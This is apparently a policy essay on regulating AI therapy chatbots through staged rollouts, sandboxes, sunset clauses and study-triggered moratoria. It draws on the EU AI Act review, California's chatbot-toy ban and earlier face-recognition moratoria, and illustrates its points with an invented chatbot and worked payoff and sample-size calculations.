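A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it may learn more as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the company will find out, if anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best guaranteed result for the public across every way the company might learn. Their rule resembles a regulatory sandbox. The company pays a fixed fee to enter, may then expand without further charge, and must stop at a hard limit.

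Over ten years of full sale, the public gains 1,000 units if the invented chatbot works and loses 1,500 if it harms, so the public should want it on sale only if the chance that it works is above 60%. If the company captures the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would want to sell at any chance above 150/1,150, or about 13%.

Below the limit, the company should be free to respond to what it learns. If its private data push the chance below 13%, the company will want to stop, and so would the public, which is more cautious. A charge on every extra user could make the company stop even when the chatbot was doing well, because the next thousand users had become too expensive.

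When use reaches the permitted limit, the regulator should give no weight to the company's wish to expand. If the company's data put the chance that the use is beneficial at 30%, it will want to continue although the public would be better off stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. It grows easily when harms are rare and severe, because every month without a disaster looks like good news. The regulator can't tell a company that believes the chance is 30% from one that believes it is 90%, since both will ask to expand. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, the public's worst-case losses can be unbounded.

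The limit also holds back a chatbot that works, so Koh and Sanguanmoo let the limit move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A result from an independent study is a reason to raise it, but enthusiasm from the company is not. A regulator without staff who can judge a study will have to keep the limit at its starting level.

Their later paper, on the speed limits described earlier, shows that of all the rules with the best guarantee, the moving cap on growth is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon. This is useful to regulators who doubt they would stick to their own rules. A threat to withdraw a popular product is much less believable, as the Makena case showed.

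The mathematics depends on assumptions that don't always hold. Both papers treat expansion as irreversible, which is less true of a subscription than of knowledge, because a subscription can be cancelled. They also assume that the company loses something when the public is harmed, which may not be true of the chatbot's maker.

Utah's pilots apply only part of this. The stages reduce how much doctors check, but neither the Doctronic proposal nor the accounts of Nolla's pilot mention a maximum number of patients in the sampling stage. Each pilot's end date is the only fixed limit, and a company can sign up many people in a year.

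### Stages for the invented chatbot

A state could let the invented chatbot out in two steps, with figures from the earlier calculations:

1. About 1,360 adults with mild or moderate depression join a study. A lottery gives half of them the chatbot for six months, and staff read the conversations. This is enough to detect a benefit of 0.17 even if a fifth drop out, and to notice if the chatbot doubles the share of people who get worse.
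2. If that goes well, 50,000 people can apply. A lottery gives half of them the chatbot now and the others a place in a year. The state counts admissions for self-harm in hospital records, which neither the users nor the company fill in. It has about an 82% chance of detecting a doubling from one injury in 1,000 users to two.

If the chatbot is harmful, the larger stage will cause about 25 extra serious injuries, compared with about 100 in a year of unrestricted sale. Officials should disclose these estimates before the stage begins. They should also appoint independent reviewers who can stop it early.

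The choice of outcome measure determines what the state will learn, and companies will prefer measures that give quick results. Agreement with doctors is a surrogate outcome for a prescribing AI, as tumour shrinkage is for a cancer drug, and minutes of use or user satisfaction could easily become one for a chatbot. Improvement in a surrogate can justify moving from a small stage to a bigger one. It shouldn't justify permanent sale unless studies of similar products have shown that improving the surrogate makes people better off.

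The German rule is the better model because permission lapses on a fixed date unless the company has delivered the agreed study, and the state needs no hearing to end it. The company should have enrolled its first participants before the chatbot goes on sale to anyone else. One short extension is reasonable, since a good study might run three months late, but repeated extensions would recreate the American problem by keeping the chatbot on sale without the study.

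If the company pays for the study and employs the people who judge the results, as in Utah's first data, the state has to audit the results. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, propose that companies selling high-risk AI pay a financial guarantee into a fund before the product enters the market, and that independent experts collect data on its effects in ordinary use. They think lawsuits alone deter too little, because a company can weigh a large profit now against a small, uncertain risk of being sued, and can limit what it pays through a settlement or bankruptcy. The guarantee would also give the developer something to lose, as the theory requires. A large guarantee would shut out a firm with ten employees, but the state could scale it to the number of users, so that a firm with a small first stage pays little.

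Some users won't want to give up a chatbot when the state ends its permission. Cancer patients pleaded with the FDA in 2011 not to withdraw its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, and people can become more personally attached to a chatbot than to a drug. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. People who had confided in a therapy chatbot for a year would probably fight harder, and some could get worse if it were shut down suddenly. The state should tell users the end date when they join, and should require the company to pay for a gradual wind-down and a referral to other care.

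*Model updates.* Doctronic's proposal counts regular updates as a safety feature. Doctors called the system overcautious, and the company says it can tune it to approve more renewals. This might well help patients, but the first stage would then have tested a more cautious system than the one later patients use. Banning all updates would be worse, because the company couldn't fix a dangerous reply. A workable compromise is to allow urgent safety fixes at any time, but require a repeat of the small stage before any change that loosens the system's limits or replaces the underlying model reaches everyone.

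*General chatbots.* Stages work only if the regulator can control who gets in, and people waiting for a place with the therapy chatbot can open ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. No regulator could limit ChatGPT to 25,000 users, but it could require changes to be introduced in stages. A company could give a new model, or a new way of answering suicidal users, to a random 1% of users first and compare them with everyone else. That group would include about 8 million people a week, far more than any drug trial and enough to reveal harms that none of the pilots above could detect. Companies already test new features this way, but the regulator would need to require them to measure the effects on users' health and show the results to someone outside the company.

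## Writing an end date or a review trigger into a ban

The German rule for health apps ends a permission automatically if the evidence doesn't arrive. A ban needs a similar mechanism, because a mistaken ban produces no injured users or lawsuits that would reveal the mistake, so it can last until a legislator happens to take an interest.

A legislature can require a ban to be reconsidered in three ways. It can include an end date, usually called a *sunset clause*, after which the ban lapses unless the legislature renews it. It can set a date by which officials must review the ban. Or it can name an event or finding, such as the result of a large trial, after which they must review it. Both kinds of review requirement are called *review triggers*.

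| Device | Example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| End date | California's ban on chatbot toys | The ban ends |
| Review date | The EU's yearly review of its AI bans | The ban continues |
| Trigger tied to evidence | New York's ban on face recognition in schools, pending a state study | The ban continues |

The last column matters most, because officials who have other work often do nothing.

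### Provisional bans in food law

Food law has the longest history of openly provisional bans. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may provisionally restrict imports when the scientific evidence is insufficient. It must use the available information, seek what is missing, and review the restriction within a reasonable period. Article 7 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, has much the same rules, and the length of a reasonable period under it depends on the kind of risk and the kind of evidence needed to settle the matter.

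A government can lose a trade case if it restricts a product and doesn't look for more evidence. Japan used to refuse each new variety of certain imported fruits until the exporter had shown that the usual pest treatment worked on that variety. The United States complained, and in 1999 the WTO's appeal body ruled that Article 5.7 didn't protect Japan. Japan had not tried to find out whether varieties really differed, although the information was fairly easy to get. It also had not reviewed the rule, though the duty to do so was only about four years old.

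In a later case about apples, the same body separated insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. Article 5.7 covers questions that researchers have hardly studied, but not ones they have studied at length and still dispute. This distinction is useful for AI. Few people have tested therapy chatbots in ordinary use, so research during a provisional ban could produce an answer. But psychologists have argued for decades about what faces reveal, and another four years of research may well not settle the dispute.

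The weak point in both laws is the word "reasonable". After losing a WTO case over its ban on five growth hormones in beef, the EU relabelled the ban as provisional in 2003 and promised to seek more complete information. The ban is still in force more than twenty years later. It may be a good ban, but calling it provisional has had little effect.

### The EU's yearly review of its AI bans

The AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of banned practices needs amending, according to the Commission's online copy of *Article 112*. The Commission must send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, and propose amendments "if necessary".

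The Commission missed its first deadline, August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It published the review on 20 May 2026 as *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). The review drew on national governments, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

Most of the governments that took part saw no need to change the list, mainly because they had no experience with it yet. National enforcement of the bans began only in August 2026, which also helps explain why no authority had announced a fine. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to the consultation proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone else as satisfied with the list, including people who left the question blank.

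The OECD's incident monitor recorded 3,791 cases between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and the Commission examined about 30% in detail.

This method is much better at revealing a missing ban than a mistaken one. If a camera humiliates a worker, a journalist may report it, and the monitor may record the story. But nobody reports that a pupil would have learned more with software that the school is banned from using, so the monitor will never record the benefits lost to a mistaken ban.

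The criteria for changing the list of bans also concern only additions. The European Commission considers a change if a new, unlisted practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other EU laws leave a gap. The report notes that most respondents didn't ask for removals, but it gives no test for removing a ban. A company with excellent evidence for a banned use therefore doesn't know what it would have to prove to get the ban lifted.

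Such a test exists for *high-risk* uses, which are legal but subject to strict duties. The Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. It can do this itself, but lifting a ban takes a new law.

One defence of the difference is that the Act bans practices that lawmakers judged abusive by nature, so good results shouldn't count in their favour. That is a fair reason to make the test for lifting a ban strict, but a poor reason to have no test, particularly for the ban on emotion recognition at work and school, where lawmakers gave weak science as one of their reasons. The Act leaves the review method to the AI Office, the Commission's own staff, who could add a test to the next review.

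The Commission did ask for evidence before widening a ban. Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to migration control, where the technology is legal but classed as high-risk. The Commission replied that it lacked empirical evidence that the duties on high-risk systems would fail to protect people.

One government also asked whether self-help therapy chatbots that aren't medical devices, like the invented chatbot, should count as high-risk. The Commission found that most of them don't fit the existing categories, and it promised close monitoring and more evidence in the coming years. It didn't say who would collect this evidence or how. If the monitoring consists only of reading incident reports, it will turn up some harms and no benefits.

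#### The ban on "nudification" tools

The Commission's main finding in the review was that the existing bans on manipulative AI didn't cover tools that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, because these tools don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

The EU closed this gap within weeks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both kinds of tool to the list of bans, and the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A company may not sell a system intended for making such images, or a general system that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards.

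Most of the pressure for the ban seems to have come from the spread of the tools, so the ban isn't good evidence that the yearly review works. Bertuzzi reported in March that lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the ban, and negotiators reached a provisional deal before the Commission published its review. The regulation's preamble does mention the duty to review, and an official finding that existing law didn't cover the images probably helped.

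The case also shows that the EU can quickly add a ban that hardly anyone opposes, but nobody has yet used the review to narrow an existing one.

The second review was due in 2026, but by early December the Commission did not appear to have published it. National authorities did compare their experience of the bans at a meeting on 18 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A company would find it very hard to sue the Commission over a late report, so little happens when it misses a deadline.

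### Whether anyone may test a banned use

If a ban also forbids the studies that could justify lifting it, reviewers will have the same evidence to consider every year.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, so a firm can film 40 volunteers in its own laboratory and score their moods. But according to the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The firm therefore can't use the exemption to try its cameras in a working call centre.

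The guidelines mention two other routes for real-world tests. One is a special regime, open to high-risk systems, that requires participants' informed consent, among other things. Under the amended Act, this regime applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5", so a banned use stays banned during the test.

The other route is a regulatory sandbox. The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, and Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces their preamble. According to the preamble, taking part should support "a path towards conformity" with the Act, and a banned use has no such path. The entry criteria in an earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), didn't expressly exclude banned practices, so a company could perhaps have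 applied, but an authority would have had little reason to accept.

The Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of a study of how people react to deceptive AI, which is legal even though the Act bans deceptive AI in products. They don't discuss emotion readers in schools, but by the same logic a university could perhaps build its own and try it in classes where pupils and parents have agreed. A company that wanted to sell the reader afterwards could hardly claim a purely scientific purpose, and the school couldn't use the scores for anything but the research. Data protection law would still apply.

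In practice, Europe allows further laboratory studies of workplace emotion recognition but almost no field studies. This does limited damage because the ban rests mainly on the power that employers and schools have over people, which a trial can't change. It would do a lot of damage if the ban rested on missing evidence. If a legislator banned the invented chatbot because nobody had tested it at home, and copied the EU's exemptions, the ban would prevent that testing.

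### California's moratorium on chatbot toys

California's ban on toys with companion chatbots, SB 867, has a sunset clause that repeals it on 1 January 2031. The bill forbids anyone to manufacture, sell or exchange such a toy, hold it for sale or offer it to a shop. Ordinary California statutes passed in 2026 take effect at the start of 2027, so the ban will last four years.

The law defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16. An earlier version of the bill said under 18, according to the drafts that CalMatters reproduces. The law excludes voice assistants that don't form a relationship with the user and video game characters that talk only about the game. Children can still talk to an ordinary chatbot on a tablet, subject to California's other rules.

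Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, argues that safety rules for this technology are at an early stage and that a pause gives the state time to write them. The case for precaution is also stronger here than for most AI uses, because the effects on small children may take years to show.

The Reason Foundation's complaint about Nevada's ban on AI therapy, that it denies people something that might help them, also applies to the toy ban. A talking toy might help a child practise a language or keep a lonely child company, and a complete ban covers carefully designed toys along with careless designs. The complaint is weaker for toys than for depression treatment, since a child who goes without the toy loses much less.

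A stronger criticism is that the text provides no way of using the four years. It orders no study, sets aside no money, tells no official to write the safety rules, and requires no review before 2031. It has no research exemption, and because it bans manufacture as well as sale, a Californian university that built a talking bear for an experiment would arguably break the law. The text doesn't clearly forbid researchers from buying toys in another state and lending them to families, but a cautious university lawyer might still refuse to allow it.

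Some evidence may turn up anyway. California's new child-safety audits of companion chatbots will cover many of the same dangers. The toys will probably stay on sale in most other states, so researchers could compare Californian children with children elsewhere. To do that well, they would have to start measuring in 2027, but nobody has been assigned to do it. A child who is three when the ban starts will be seven when it ends, barely enough time to see an effect on friendships.

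If nobody acts, companies can sell the toys again on 1 January 2031, subject to any other laws in force then, and legislators will know about as much as they did in 2026.

### How earlier moratoria ended

Three bans on face recognition show how differently a temporary ban can end.

| Ban | First end date | Work to do in the meantime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, police body cameras (AB 1215) | 1 January 2023 | None | The ban lapsed |
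| New York State, schools | 1 July 2022, or later if the education commissioner had not yet decided | A study by the state's technology office | A ban on face recognition with no end date |
| Italy, cameras in public places | 31 December 2023 | Parliament was to pass a full law | Parliament extended the ban to the end of 2025 |

California's ban began in 2020 and expired in January 2023, after a bill to make it permanent failed in 2022. The ban ended because its supporters didn't win the second vote needed to keep it, even though the legislature still hadn't learned whether the technology was safe.

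New York passed its law after one school district, Lockport, had switched on a face recognition system. The law tied the ban to a decision by the state's education commissioner, who had to consider a study of the risks and benefits. The study appeared in August 2023, more than a year after the ban could first have ended. Because the law had no automatic end date, the ban stayed in force during the delay.

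The report concluded that the risks of face recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. It noted that most school shooters are current students, whom a system that looks for unwelcome strangers wouldn't flag. In September 2023 the commissioner banned face recognition in schools and let districts decide on other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. The report gathered existing research and opinions and didn't include a field trial, but the commissioner still gave reasons for the ban and limited it to the technology those reasons covered.

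Italy's moratorium was meant to last until Parliament passed a law to replace it. Parliament still hadn't written that law as the end date approached, so it postponed the end date. An end date can push a legislature to vote, but extending a ban is quicker than writing the law that would replace it.

### Research on temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), explains much of this by the political effort it takes to pass laws. An ordinary law is hard to pass, but it then stays in force unless its opponents can win a majority to repeal it. A temporary law is easier to pass, since doubters can accept it for a few years, but its supporters must go through that effort again to renew it. Gersen sees an advantage in temporary laws when information is poor, because lawmakers can act early and decide again when they know more.

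The second vote will be better informed only if someone has produced new evidence by then. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply to a limited group for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate the results. SB 867 has an end date but does not set up an experiment. Ranchordás also discusses the worry that temporary laws leave companies unable to plan. Companies can plan reasonably well if the law states from the start when it ends and what will decide its future. Italy's companies knew the end date but had no way to guess what would follow.

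In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for US programmes in which officials revise safety rules as knowledge improves and also take steps to improve that knowledge. They found only a handful.

Their best example is the limit on fine particles in the air. When the Environmental Protection Agency set it in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind it. Congress paid for a large research programme, independent scientists advised on what to study, and another institute reanalysed the disputed data and largely confirmed the results. By law the agency must review its air quality limits every five years. It has often been late, but citizens can sue over delays, and judges have ordered it to finish reviews. The EU's yearly review has no comparable research funding, and most people have no right to sue over it.

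### What the study adds to the end date

The payoffs for the invented chatbot depend heavily on the study. Over ten years of sale, the chatbot yields 1,000 units if it works and −1,500 if it does harm. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and a four-year ban comes first. Suppose also that a study, if there is one, reduces the payoff by 10 units and determines whether the chatbot works or does harm.

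| Rule | If it works | If it harms | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-year ban, no study, then sale | 600 | −900 | −150 |
| Four-year ban with a study, then the right choice | 590 | −10 | 290 |
| Four-year ban with a study that legislators ignore, then sale | 590 | −910 | −160 |

On these figures, a temporary ban with no study is never the best choice. If the chatbot has an even chance of working, a permanent ban is better, because nobody learns anything during the temporary ban and the state then allows sale when the odds still favor a ban. If the chance is above 60%, a temporary ban is better than a permanent one, but allowing sale immediately is better than either.

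The calculation leaves out developments that might still justify a plain moratorium. Other states could produce useful evidence, the company might improve its product, or parents and doctors might learn to spot trouble. A legislator who counts on any of these should say so when passing the ban.

The study's result must change the rule automatically, because otherwise nobody has to act on it. An automatic change also makes a company more likely to pay for the study. Suppose the study costs $5 million, selling the chatbot would earn the company $50 million, and the company sees a 40% chance of passing. If passing ends the ban, the study is worth $20 million to the company. If passing only allows the company to ask for a new law, and it sees a 20% chance of getting one, the study is worth $4 million. That is less than the study costs, so the company won't run it.

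### A clause for the invented chatbot

A state that wanted to ban the chatbot for now could write something like this:

1. For three years, nobody may sell a chatbot to the public as a treatment for depression.
2. The ban doesn't apply to a study that an ethics committee has approved and the researchers have registered in advance, whether a company or a university runs it.
3. A company that wants its chatbot tested pays the cost into a fund within six months. The health department uses the money to commission the study from a university that has no ties to the company.
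4. The chatbot passes if, after a year, its users' depression scores are significantly better than those of people without it, and if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious injuries among users is no higher than 0.3%. An independent panel counts the injuries from hospital records, including those of people who dropped out.
5. If the chatbot passes, the ban ends for that chatbot when the panel reports, and the company may start a supervised stage with a limited number of users. If it fails, the ban continues for three more years on the same terms.
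6. If there is no result after three years because the company didn't pay or withdrew, the ban continues for three more years. If the company paid and the department didn't deliver, the company may sell to up to 25,000 users and must report serious injuries until the result arrives.
7. If a registered trial of a similar chatbot elsewhere, of at least the same size, reports a result, the department must reconsider the ban within 90 days and publish its reasons.

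#### How many people the study needs

By the earlier calculations, a study needs about 540 people per group to detect the expected benefit of 0.17, but it needs about 1,000 chatbot users, none of them seriously injured, to put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of serious injury.

The comparison group doesn't have to grow with the group that gets the chatbot. The precision of the benefit estimate depends on the sum 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 540 people in each, the sum is about 0.0037. With 1,000 users, it stays the same if the comparison group has about 370 people. So 1,370 people are enough to answer both questions, only 290 more than are needed to estimate the benefit alone. If a fifth dropped out, the university would have to recruit about 1,700, which is fewer than the Mexican app trial enrolled.

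Requiring a record with no injuries would be a mistake, though. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 people would suffer a serious injury in a year without any chatbot. Even a chatbot that harmed nobody would therefore have only a 37% chance of getting through a year with 1,000 users and no injury. If it also had to show its benefit, and had an 80% chance of doing so, it would pass about 30% of the time. The state would wrongly ban most good chatbots while appearing to follow the evidence.

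The clause therefore limits the injury rate instead of requiring zero injuries. If one user is injured, the university can enrol more people, and with no further injuries the upper confidence limit on the rate falls back to 0.3% at about 1,600 users. With two injuries, it takes about 2,100. Under this rule, a chatbot that adds no injuries passes the safety part about 71% of the time. Repeated checking raises the pass rate for a chatbot with a true injury rate of exactly 0.3% from 5% to about 9%.

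The test is still too weak to reliably catch the harmful chatbot from the earlier calculations. The chatbot's injury rate of two in 1,000 is below the limit, and it would pass the safety part more than a quarter of the time. A chatbot that passes the test therefore moves to the larger supervised stage described earlier, with 25,000 users, rather than straight to open sale.

#### Why the default depends on who failed

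If nothing has been learned after three years, the odds have not changed, and at even odds the ban is still the better choice. However, if the ban always continued, its supporters would have a reason to withhold funding from the study, and if it always lapsed, the company would have a reason to wait. The clause therefore penalizes whichever side delays the study.

It is unfair that users, not officials, bear the risk if the department fails. The cap of 25,000 users, a quarter of the expected market, reduces the expected loss at even odds from 25 units a year to about 6. A state that finds even this unacceptable could give the study to a body it can't easily underfund, or let the company hire a university from an approved list if the department misses its date.

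The company may object that it pays for the whole study and still faces three years without sales. If the state wanted a faster answer, it could share the cost, and it has good reason to, because it can learn something about other chatbots from a result about one. Small firms that couldn't pay alone could test their chatbots against one shared comparison group, so each would avoid recruiting most of the 370 people who don't get a chatbot.

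Opponents of AI therapy may object to item 5 because they think no machine should treat anyone, whatever the trial results. They should vote for a permanent ban and give that reason. If they support the clause to get a three-year ban, then argue for renewal after the chatbot has passed the trial, the company will have paid for a trial that could never have changed their minds.

No clause can stop a later legislature from rewriting the standard. But if the state published the standard three years earlier, it is harder to claim, once the result is in, that a different one counted. For the same reason, the department should settle on the questionnaire, the definition of a serious injury and the version of the chatbot before the first person enrols. If the company replaces the model during the study, the university should report the results for each version separately, and only the version that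 passed should go on to the next stage.
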